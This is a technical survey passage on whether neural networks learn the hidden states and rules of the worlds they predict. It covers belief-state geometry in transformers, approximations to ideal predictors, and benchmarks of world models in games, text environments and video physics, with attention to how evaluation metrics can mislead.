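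A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each symbol moves the point by a fixed rule. An A, for example, moves every point nearer the A corner, which shrinks and bends the whole triangle into a smaller region. The three symbols produce three such regions, the next symbol produces three smaller ones inside each, and so on, so the set of all reachable beliefs is a fractal. According to a reply in *Is it accurate to summarize the headline result as follows?*, a comment thread on LessWrong, the team chose Mess3 because such an intricate shape, computed in advance from the rules, would be hard to find in a network by accident.

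Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the symbols alone. They then used ordinary linear regression to predict the three exact probabilities for each sequence from the 64 activations at the end of the last layer. The fitted points reproduced the fractal.

With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest, the error was about the same. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, so that the fractal was intact but no longer matched the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also blurred earlier in training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved.

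These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network represents only its next-symbol probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of state A, and likewise for the other two, so such a network would contain a smaller copy of the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second world that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. For a learner that knows its place in this cycle and has just seen the first bit, the next bit is a fair coin toss whatever the first one was, but the learner must remember the first to predict the third. Many of the 36 belief states in this world share the same next-symbol probabilities. The distances between beliefs in the network closely followed the distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit),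 and followed the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (0.31). This is better evidence than the fractal that the network represents beliefs, although they showed up only when the regression used all the layers together.

### How attention approximates the update

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network performs Bayesian updating. It is not obvious how a transformer could, because each update starts from the result of the last one, while attention combines all the earlier symbols at once.

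In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) analyzed single-layer transformers and found that attention on Mess3 adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on distant ones. In the two-state world, this method gives wrong probabilities. One 1 raises the probability of A at the next step from 0.5 to 0.74, a correction of 0.24, and the correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 for each step further back. After 1, 1 the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.932, but the exact answer is 0.835. After three 1s the sum is 1.086, which is too large to be a probability. The sum overshoots because each correction is the size it would be if its symbol were the only evidence.

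The activations just after attention formed a fractal that differed from the fractal of correct beliefs, and equations for the additive shortcut predicted its form. The next feed-forward stage turned it into a close match for the correct fractal. So the network approximates Bayesian updating, at least in this world, in a way that suits its architecture.

### Is a readable belief a belief the network uses?

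A linear fit shows that the activations contain information about the belief, but not that training put it there or, as with the Othello probes, that the network uses it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism about the role of training. It trained 15 two-layer transformers on worlds with four hidden states and six symbols. In the easy version, three of the states each emit a characteristic symbol over 70% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time. The table gives the divergence between the exact beliefs and those that a linear fit recovered from three sources, so lower is better.

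| World | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols, without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference to the fit. A transformer with random weights still passes recent symbols into its activations, and in these worlds the recent symbols nearly determine the belief. This doesn't overturn the Mess3 finding, where the fit improved during training, but a high R² is weak evidence of learning without an untrained network for comparison.

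The hard world is a weaker test than it looks. Training stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the optimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The symbols in the hard world carry so little information about the state that a predictor which ignored the sequence and always assigned each symbol its long-run frequency would also have met this criterion, coming within 0.019 nats by a calculation from the published probabilities. Experimenters should therefore compare a network's excess loss with that of a trivial predictor as well as with zero.

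To test whether the network uses the belief, Abdullah X edited its activations, as in the Othello experiments. He sorted the activations into four groups, one for each hidden state, and replaced the activation at one position with one from another sequence. In the easy world, the network's predictions changed far more when the replacement came from a different group than when it came from the same group (a divergence of 0.236 against 0.009). The difference was smaller in the medium world and almost vanished in the hard one. The networks were small and the work is a single-author preprint, but the experiment shows that testing whether a belief is readable can give a different answer from testing whether the network uses it. In the easy world, the belief was as readable before training as after it, but the trained network's output still depended on the groups.

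Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran both kinds of test on six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters produced by a hidden Markov world, without training it on such worlds, and compared its prediction at every position with the exact probabilities. The divergence fell steeply over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. For the largest model, it typically settled at the level of an ideal predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Linear fits recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

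They then shifted the activations at the last ten positions, along the directions the fit had identified, towards the belief that a different history would have produced. In the later layers, this moved the model's predictions to roughly what the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not. This is good evidence that the model uses the belief, though Balcells and colleagues point out that the edit may work only because it changes the next-symbol probabilities, which the belief determines. It is still unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. They also chose worlds that the models already predicted well.

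A network can also stop using a belief that it still represents. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a world whose hidden state had two parts, then trained them further to choose actions whose reward depended on only one part. After fine-tuning on a demonstrator's choices, a linear fit could still recover most of the belief about the irrelevant part. It recovered the component that affects the next symbol 98% as well as before fine-tuning, and the component that matters only for later symbols 75% as well. To measure use, they compared pairs of histories that differed only in their evidence about the irrelevant part. The effect of this difference on the network's choice of action had fallen to 15% of its original size. The same network's predictions of the next symbol still depended on that evidence, so whether a network uses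 a belief depends on which output is measured.

### When the rules vary from sequence to sequence

In the Mess3 experiments, every training sequence came from the same world. If each sequence instead comes from a new world, training can't reveal the next world's rules, so the best predictor has to infer them from the sequence so far. It does this by updating the probability of each possible program, as in the example of the lamp and the blue button.

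*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) begins with two training sets of coin flips. In one, each sequence comes from a coin whose chance of a 1 is either 0.2 or 0.8. In the other, the chance can be anywhere between 0 and 1. After ten 1s in a row, the ideal predictor gives another 1 a probability of almost exactly 0.8 for the first set and 11/12 for the second. On the same test sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the network trained on the first set had a total loss over 256 predictions that was 2.293 bits lower than that of the network trained on the second. The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits.

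Harder families needed larger networks. In one family, each symbol stood for a pair of values that followed independent rules, and the code linking pairs to symbols changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks were still about 0.14 bits per symbol worse than a predictor that knew the rules. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs had a similar gap of 0.124 bits. Eight-layer networks with more training reduced the gap to 0.040 bits, close to the optimum of 0.038 for a predictor that has to infer the rules.

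The ideal predictor also made it possible to predict how networks fail. Feder and Urbanke trained a network with a fixed code, then scrambled the symbols after training. The ideal predictor for the original family, which cannot represent the scrambled world, did 2.299 bits per symbol worse than a predictor given the rules, and the network did 2.309 bits worse. "Optimal" here always means optimal for the family used in training, so a network that comes close to the optimal predictor also predicts poorly in worlds which that predictor cannot represent.

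### Training on random programs

The broadest family is the set of all computer programs. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for it. The predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. No computer can run this predictor, because Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs never finish.

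Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to approximate Solomonoff induction by training networks to predict the next token in the output of randomly sampled programs. The programs were in a minimal language with seven instructions. The researchers ran each one for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. The networks never saw the programs themselves.

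We know how close the networks came to the optimal predictor only for a much narrower family of sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. A branching tree specifies how many bits matter in each case. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and for the depth used in the test, 24, the number of trees is about three million digits long. An algorithm named Context Tree Weighting can still average over all of them exactly, because it combines the results for each branch instead of listing whole trees. The largest transformer matched this optimal predictor, and the largest LSTM (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time) came close. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. A network can therefore match the optimal predictor at the lengths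 it was trained on without having learned a procedure that works on longer sequences.

For the random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues had only an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. If a 30-bit program produced a sequence, the ideal predictor gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−30), so its total loss is at most 30 bits. All of the networks beat this bound on average, which is impressive because the bound is calculated from the program, while the networks had to work from its output. This doesn't show that the networks were near the optimum. If about 1,000 programs of that length produced the same sequence, the ideal loss would be about 20 bits, and a network with a loss of 25 bits would beat the bound but still be about 5 bits worse than the ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how many of the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for networks that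 only approximate it.

### When the exact belief is out of reach

A belief state assigns a probability to every hidden state, and each new part of the world multiplies the number of states. Fifty lamps that are each on or off have about 10¹⁵ joint states. If the learner gets a separate signal from each lamp, the experimenter can update fifty small beliefs instead. But if the lamps switch at different rates and the learner sees only how many are lit, every observation is evidence about all of them, so the experimenter can't update the beliefs separately. Shai and colleagues expect the same difficulty with board games and natural language, where the belief would also have more dimensions than the network has activations.

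Some large problems have simple answers because of their structure. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses worlds that pair each input with a different output. For 20 inputs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, but after the learner has seen 15 of the pairs, the correct prediction for a new input is a probability of 1/5 for each unused output. The test compares the entropy of the network's predictions with the exact entropy. This is a weaker check than measuring divergence, since a network could spread its probability evenly over five wrong outputs and still have the right entropy.

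Where no such structure exists, the experimenter can approximate the belief by simulation. In the two-state world, this could mean running 10,000 copies, half starting in each state, letting each emit a symbol, and keeping those that emit the symbol the learner saw. If that symbol is a 1, about 4,000 copies in A and 1,000 in B remain, which gives the correct probability of 0.8 for A. After twenty symbols almost none would be left, so a particle filter, the standard version of this method, makes extra copies of the remaining ones at each step. Its answers contain sampling error, and it can fail to follow the real state if no remaining copy is close to it, so it is wise to check the filter first on a version of the world small enough for the exact calculation.

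An experimenter who can't compute the optimal loss can still put limits on it. Any predictor that uses only the observations gives an upper limit. In the two-state world, predicting with the exact probabilities given the last symbol has an average loss of 0.939 bits, and using the last three symbols lowers it to 0.914. A predictor that is also told the previous hidden state, which the program can reveal but no learner sees, gives a lower limit of 0.827 bits. The optimal loss, about 0.91 bits, lies between these limits. A network with a loss of 0.95 bits is certainly not optimal, but one with a loss of 0.912 might be, and the experimenter would need a tighter limit to tell.

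## Testing whether a model computes what an action changes

In most worlds, a single action changes very little. When the player in a survival game picks up a stone, almost all of the terrain and inventory stay the same. A model that predicts the next state by copying the present one will therefore be right about nearly everything without computing anything about the action. This distorts any score that counts how much of the predicted state matches the true one. Weather forecasting has long had the same problem, because a forecast of no change is hard to beat when conditions change slowly.

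### Scoring only what changed

Suppose a state has 100 fields and an action changes two of them. A model that predicts no changes still gets 98% of the fields right, so F1 is a fairer score than the share of matching fields. F1 is twice the number of correctly predicted changes, divided by the number of predicted changes plus the number of actual changes. It reaches 100% only if the model predicts every change and no others. The experimenter can count a change as correct if the model names the right field, or require the right new value as well.

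| Prediction | Matching fields | F1 for naming the fields | F1 with the right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the present state | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Names both changes but gets one value wrong | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| Gets both changes right but invents three more | 97% | 57% | 57% |

Only the model in the last row computed both consequences of the action, and it has the fewest matching fields.

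Lin designed the Scratch tests around this problem. In the basket game, pressing the right arrow changes six of the state's 496 fields, so copying the previous state gets 98.8% of the fields right. A model that wrongly predicts that the basket moves the full 40 steps, past the edge of the stage, and predicts no other change also gets 98.8% right. It scores 28.6% on identifying which fields changed, because it names only one of the six, and 0% when the new value must also be right.

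F1 cannot be used when an action changes nothing, because there is no change to find. Lin reports accuracy on those items separately.

### Frontier models in Scratch worlds

The benchmark has 892 items, and replaying each project on the fixed virtual machine supplies the answer key. The items cover four tasks:

- predicting the state after one action;
- saying whether an event will happen during a series of actions, and which chain of rules leads to it;
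- predicting how a run would have turned out if one thing had been different;
- predicting the state after as many as 20 actions, with no corrections along the way.

Copying the present state matched 91.4% of fields on the long-horizon items from generated projects, but scored 0% on one-step items in which something changed. These figures come from different items, though the basket game shows the same contrast on a single item. A simple rule of thumb for applying the action scored 10.3% on generated projects and 0% on real ones, while replaying the project scores 100%.

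Lin then tested seven frontier language models, giving them the current state and the action but not the program. On generated projects, Opus-5 scored 30.0% for identifying the changed fields and giving their correct values, Kimi-K3 27.3% and GPT-5.6-Sol 14.0%. The other four scored 5% or less. One of those four scored 0% on the changes and 100% on the items where nothing changed, the same scores that copying the current state would get.

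The small number of items makes the ranking unreliable. Only 17 of the generated one-step items contain a change. The published precision and recall are consistent with a total of 33 changed fields, of which Opus-5 got nine right and GPT-5.6-Sol got three. The result for real projects is clearer, because no model computed any new value correctly in the 72 items with a change.

However, a low score is hard to interpret when the model isn't given the program, because some of the answers probably can't be determined from the state alone. If so, even an ideal reasoner would score below 100%, and we don't know how far below.

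Lin therefore repeated the test on generated projects with the full program visible. Every model improved, by between 22.3 and 51.7 percentage points, which shows that missing rules caused much of the failure. The new scores ranged from 41.9% to 55.4%. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from third place to first, so guessing the rules from a state and following written rules appear to be different skills. The remaining shortfall, which can't be due to missing information, came mostly from changes that the models missed or invented. Wrong values for correctly named fields accounted for at most 6.1 points.

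This is good evidence that the models often fail to carry out rules they can read, at least without running code. An agent that could load the project into the virtual machine would get every answer right. Lin also has no human scores for comparison, and a person tracing several Scratch scripts by hand would make mistakes too.

More reasoning did not reliably help when the program was hidden. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 0% to 20.0% with higher effort, but fell to 14.0% at the highest setting. Access to a command line and files, but not to the program or the virtual machine, raised Opus-5's score to 36.9% and lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's to 10.5%.

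### Causes and counterfactuals

The causal test has 120 items, and the event in question happens in half of them, so a model that always answers "no" scores 50%. The seven models scored between 50.0% and 52.5%. In 840 predictions, they said the event would happen only 12 times, and ten of those were correct. No model recovered an exact chain of rules.

Many of these models rarely invented a causal chain, but only because they almost never predicted an event. Most of the experiments also hid the program, so it may have been unreasonable to expect the exact chain, because a model can't name a rule it has no way of discovering. The failure to predict events is more informative, though some events may not have been identifiable either.

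In the counterfactual test, replaying the altered run changed something in 33 items and nothing in 127. This table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | F1 when something changes | Accuracy when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Opus-5 | 34.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 33.7% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.7% | 100% |

Kimi-K3 found the most consequences, but it also predicted changes in most of the cases where there were none. Across the seven models, those that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other (rank correlation −0.75). A single average would hide this, and because 127 of the 160 items were unchanged, it would favour a model that seldom predicts change.

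### How errors compound over a rollout

A model that plans ahead bases each new prediction on its own earlier ones. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the probability that 100 steps contain no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To keep 90% of 100-step rollouts free of errors, the model would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Errors are seldom independent. Suppose a model of a survival game makes mistakes only during fights, and one in ten 100-step runs includes a fight. If the model averages ten mistakes in each run with a fight, its accuracy across all steps is 99%, but 90% of the runs contain no error. Errors can also cause more errors, because after a mistake the model is predicting from a state the world never reached, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

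A single mistake can matter a lot in the basket game. When the score reaches 10, the game moves up a level, the backdrop changes and the apples speed up. A model that fails to count one catch will stay one point short and keep simulating the old level after the real game has moved to the next, even though nearly 98% of the fields can still match.

On Lin's 200 long-horizon items, average accuracy over all fields fell by 6.9 points as the number of actions increased from two to 20. For fields that the screen doesn't show, such as variables and pending messages, it fell by 14.2 points. After 20 actions the models still matched between 88.3% and 94.5% of all fields, but this is close to the 91.4% that copying scored on a similar set of items.

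### Ten simple physics tasks

When a prediction goes wrong in a complicated game, it is hard to tell which rule the model has failed to learn. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *SMALLWORLDS* with ten tasks that isolate basic physical principles in the physics engine MuJoCo. The tasks include free fall, a pendulum, an elastic collision, and bodies that roll or spin. The objects are simple solids such as balls and boxes, and each action applies a force or torque to the main object. The model receives the whole state, including velocities, and there is no randomness, so it has all the information it needs.

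The experiment compared four designs that learned from the same randomly collected runs:

- a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), taken from the reinforcement learning system DreamerV3;
- a transformer;
- Diffusion Forcing, which generates a sequence by gradually removing noise from it;
- MoSim, which learns equations for how fast the state changes.

Each model received ten true steps and then predicted the next 90 from its own output. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the physics tasks and for the Atari game Pong, taken from an existing benchmark. Each column has its own units, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

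| Model | Spin | Roll | Circular motion | Rotation | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,683.9 |

MoSim was the most accurate on three of these four physics tasks and by far the worst at Pong. It is built for states that change smoothly according to equations, and the experimenters specified which numbers were positions and which were velocities. This suits a spinning box but not a video game in which the state can change abruptly. MoSim's success on the physics tasks therefore reflects what was built in as well as what it learned.

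Over longer rollouts, MoSim's small errors grew exponentially. The other models' errors grew less, which the paper attributes to their falling back on a basic understanding of the dynamics. Alternatively, their predictions may already have been so inaccurate that they had less room to get worse. On the spinning task, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and was then easy to predict. It would help if the table also included the error from repeating the last true state, to show how much of each model's accuracy copying could explain.

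### Ranking possible next states in Crafter-OO

Predicting a whole state is harder when the world includes chance. Khan and colleagues tested whether a model could instead recognise the true next state among false ones. Their system, OneLife, learns the rules of Crafter-OO from a single episode. A language model explores the game, then writes candidate laws in Python, each with a condition and an effect. The system then weights the laws so that together they assign a high probability to what happened, which leaves laws that predict badly with little influence.

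For each test step, the program adds false next states to the true one, for a total of seven to eleven candidates. One measure is how often the model gives the true state the highest probability. Another is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's predicted state into the true one.

| Method | True state ranked first | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |
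| WorldCoder, which assumes there is no chance | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by the older PoE-World method | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, without learned weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

Weighting the laws by the PoE-World method gave an edit distance less than a tenth of the random model's, but it ranked the true state first only about two percentage points more often than the random model did. The copying problem helps to explain this. The random model has a large edit distance because it alters things that should stay the same, so a model can get a much lower one just by leaving them unchanged. Ranking the true state first depends instead on the few details that distinguish it from the false states.

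OneLife scored higher than the PoE-World method in 16 of 23 test scenarios, where the score is the average of 1 divided by the true state's rank. But it ranked a false state first more than 80% of the time, so it had learned only part of the game.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether OneLife could identify the better of two plans. In each of three scenarios, they wrote a good plan and a bad one, such as making a sword before fighting zombies or attacking them immediately. They ran both plans in the learned model and in the real game. OneLife ranked the better plan higher every time, even though some plans took more than 30 steps. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would pick the better plan in all three scenarios one time in eight, and the plans were designed to differ.

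### Language models as simulators of text worlds

A language model can simulate a text-based world by reading an agent's action and writing the world's response. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in five environments. They prompted existing models with three examples and separately fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table shows how often the predicted response exactly matched the real one.

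| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

The consistency ratio measures whether the accuracy lasts over a whole task. An agent attempts the task inside the fine-tuned simulator, and the experimenters then replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. The figures are averages over seven agents.

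TextWorld has a high ratio despite its low accuracy because exact matching counts a simulator's correct description of a room as an error when the wording differs. In WebShop, the simulator has to invent the search results, so an agent may choose a product that the real shop doesn't show. When the experimenters started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

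The ratio can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld, where it completed 7.7% of tasks both in the real environment and through the replayed actions. With so few successes, the ratio is weak evidence of how the simulator would handle successful play. Elsewhere GPT-4o-mini's ratios were often low. The simulator was trained on the play of a stronger agent, GPT-4o, so GPT-4o-mini's poor choices probably led to situations that were rare in the training data. In a separate SciWorld experiment with less data, training the simulator on the play of four agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

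In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also had the advantage of receiving the full initial state, including things hidden from the agent. The prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may understate what current models can do. The more lasting finding is that a small model trained on enough recorded play can imitate a rule-governed text world very closely, but does much worse when the responses depend on a large catalogue it can't access.

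### Physics tests of video models

Video has its own form of the copying problem, because most of each frame may be a background that never moves. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators to continue a clip from its opening frames. The clips came from a two-dimensional simulator of simple moving and colliding shapes, so their exact motion was known. The generators succeeded under familiar conditions and improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, but failed under conditions outside the training range.

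*Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports errors in the balls' velocity for this simulated world. It also includes Galileo, a 2015 system that combines a neural network with a physics engine.

| Model and number of training videos | Steady motion, familiar | Steady motion, outside range | Collision, familiar | Collision, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large video model, 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
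| Large video model, 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 | 0.015 | 0.161 |
| Galileo, 30,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.054 |

Training the large video model on a hundred times as much data did not reduce its error on unfamiliar steady motion. It did reduce the error on unfamiliar collisions, but that error was still about ten times as large as on familiar ones. Galileo was less accurate than the video model under familiar conditions, but its accuracy barely dropped under unfamiliar ones, presumably because its engine already contained the laws of motion.

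Kang and colleagues concluded that their models imitated the most similar training example instead of learning a general rule. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, velocity and shape. This is a serious failure for a world model, because a ball's colour has no effect on its motion. But these models were trained only on simulated shapes, while commercial generators learn from far more varied footage.

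Tests of larger generators have found related problems. *PISA Experiments* (2025) reported that most generated videos of a dropped object got even the basic fall wrong. Physics-IQ, as described in *Cosmos 3* (2026), compares generated videos with recordings of 396 real scenes involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. According to *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark announcement from the AI company Reka, Physics-IQ found that a video's visual realism is largely unrelated to whether its physics is right. Zidan and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that video models capture regularities, such as objects usually falling, without enforcing physical laws.

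A correct video does not prove that a model computed the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that a generator may make an apple fall only because the text prompt said it would. Changing the scene is a better test. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) removed the ground from under objects, a condition absent from training. The paper's own model, which tracks the scene in three dimensions, still produced plausible motion, while a fine-tuned Cosmos video model often left the objects hanging in the air. *PhysResponse* (2026) also tests video generators with controlled interventions.

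### Does a model need to predict everything?

All of these scores rank a more accurate prediction higher, even though it may be less useful to an agent making decisions. Suppose 20 of a game's 100 fields describe clouds and one gives the player's health. A model that gets all the cloud fields wrong and everything else right scores 80%, while one that gets only the health wrong scores 99%. The first is much more useful to a player who needs to know when to run away. Scoring only the changed fields doesn't solve this, because clouds change too.

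Yu and colleagues trace this concern to reinforcement learning, where researchers found that how accurately a model predicts the next step often has little to do with how well an agent performs when using it. One response is the principle of value equivalence. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from then on, which the agent can estimate by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. Two models are equivalent for a given set of policies and ways of valuing states if they always produce the same estimates.

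Suppose an action leads half the time to a room worth 10 points and otherwise to one worth nothing. A model that predicts it always leads to a room worth 5 points is wrong about the outcomes but gives the correct expected value. An agent that wants to maximize its average points can use this model without choosing worse actions. But if the agent needs at least 8 points to open a door, its true chance of success is one half, while the model predicts zero. Whether a detail matters therefore depends on the goal, and a model meant for many goals can leave out far fewer details.

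A model with high average accuracy can also mislead an agent that uses it to choose plans. If the model greatly overrates 1% of possible plans, an agent that compares 1,000 plans will encounter about ten overrated ones, and will tend to choose one of them because their predicted results look so good. A flawed model can still be useful, however. In the WebShop experiment, a purchase ended the task and could not be undone, so the agents simulated it first and bought the product only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%, although the simulator was wrong about roughly a fifth of the shop's responses.

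WorldModelGym measures usefulness more directly. Reka trains an agent to play a game and then freezes the agent. The agent plays once while seeing the real game and once while seeing only the world model's predictions of it, but in both cases its actions take effect in the real game. The score is the agent's real reward when it sees the predictions divided by its reward when it sees the real game. If an agent earns 200 points normally and 150 with the predictions, the model scores 0.75. In games with chance, the model periodically receives the real observations, so it isn't penalised indefinitely for predicting a different but possible outcome.

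This score ignores any error that doesn't affect the agent's play, which is an advantage if that agent is the intended user but a drawback if the model has to answer other questions. For example, a model with all the side streets in the wrong place could get a perfect score if the driving agent never leaves the main road.

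## Testing whether learned structure carries over to new tasks

A network trained to predict moves or positions may have learned only what that task requires. An experimenter can test whether it has learned more by giving it new tasks that depend on the same state. Someone who can follow the walker along the five-position line will learn a rule such as "a lamp is lit at positions 2, 3 and 5" from a few examples, much more easily than someone who knows only which moves are legal next.

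In 2025, Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. Every learner needs one, because a finite set of examples always fits many rules. The researchers fine-tune a trained network (train it a little further) on many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the true state, then examine how it extends each dataset to new inputs. Unlike the probes in the Othello and chess experiments, this one doesn't read the network's activations.

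### Random labels on the five-position line

In a world with finitely many states, the test works like this:

1. Toss a coin for each state to give it a label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 runs and label each one with the label of the state it ends in.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these examples.
4. Record the labels it predicts for a fixed set of other runs.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

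Accuracy would be a poor measure, because in a large world most states never appear among the 100 examples, and their labels could be either 0 or 1. The test instead compares the network's predictions for pairs of runs, using two scores:

- **R-IB**, the inductive bias towards respecting state, measures how often the network gives the same label to two runs that end in the same state.
- **D-IB**, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, measures how often it gives different labels to two runs that end in different states.

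Each state's label is set by a coin toss, so even an ideal learner gives two different states different labels only half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect.

On the line, the runs R and R R L both end at position 2, and R R ends at position 3. This table compares an ideal learner with one that uses only the last move.

| True labels of positions 2 and 3 | Ideal learner: R, R R L, R R | Last-move learner: R, R R L, R R |
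|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The ideal learner always gives R and R R L the same label, and gives R and R R different labels half the time, so it scores 1 on both measures. The last-move learner gives R and R R L the same label no more often than chance, and never gives R and R R different labels, so it scores 0 on both. Both measures are needed because a network that always answers "0" has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

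### Five kinds of network

Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs on the five-position line and on Othello. One was a transformer. The other four (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2), unlike the transformer, carry a running summary of the past. After next-token training, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and over 99% of the time in Othello. Each cell below gives a design's score with random initial weights, then its score after next-token training.

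| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

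On the line, learning to predict moves raised every network's score for respecting state, but no score came close to 1, and the transformer's was the lowest. All the networks scored well when the line had only two positions, and their scores fell as it got longer. In Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than one with random weights at respecting state, and worse at distinguishing states.

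A network can apparently treat two move sequences alike when predicting moves and still treat them differently after fine-tuning on a new task. That would reconcile this result with the earlier compression test, in which an Othello network trained on random games almost always treated equivalent sequences alike when predicting moves.

The Othello scores, however, come from a narrow sample of 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of one another. The experimenters chose these because two games in ordinary transcripts usually reach the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by comparing lists of moves. The scores also depend on the size of the fine-tuning datasets. When the datasets grew from 10 to 500 examples, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

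### Do the scores predict success on new tasks?

Vafa and colleagues then trained the Othello networks on three new questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Networks that had learned to predict moves did better than networks with random weights on all three questions, for all five designs. On the first question, the transformer's accuracy was 96% with training on moves and 75% without it. The transformer had therefore learned something from predicting moves that helped with the new questions, even though that training did not improve its inductive bias scores.

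The paper nevertheless concludes that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on new tasks. It combines the scores into a single ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance, but omits their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, apart from rounding, and shows that a higher ratio went with worse performance. For accuracy on the edge question, the correlation is −0.96.

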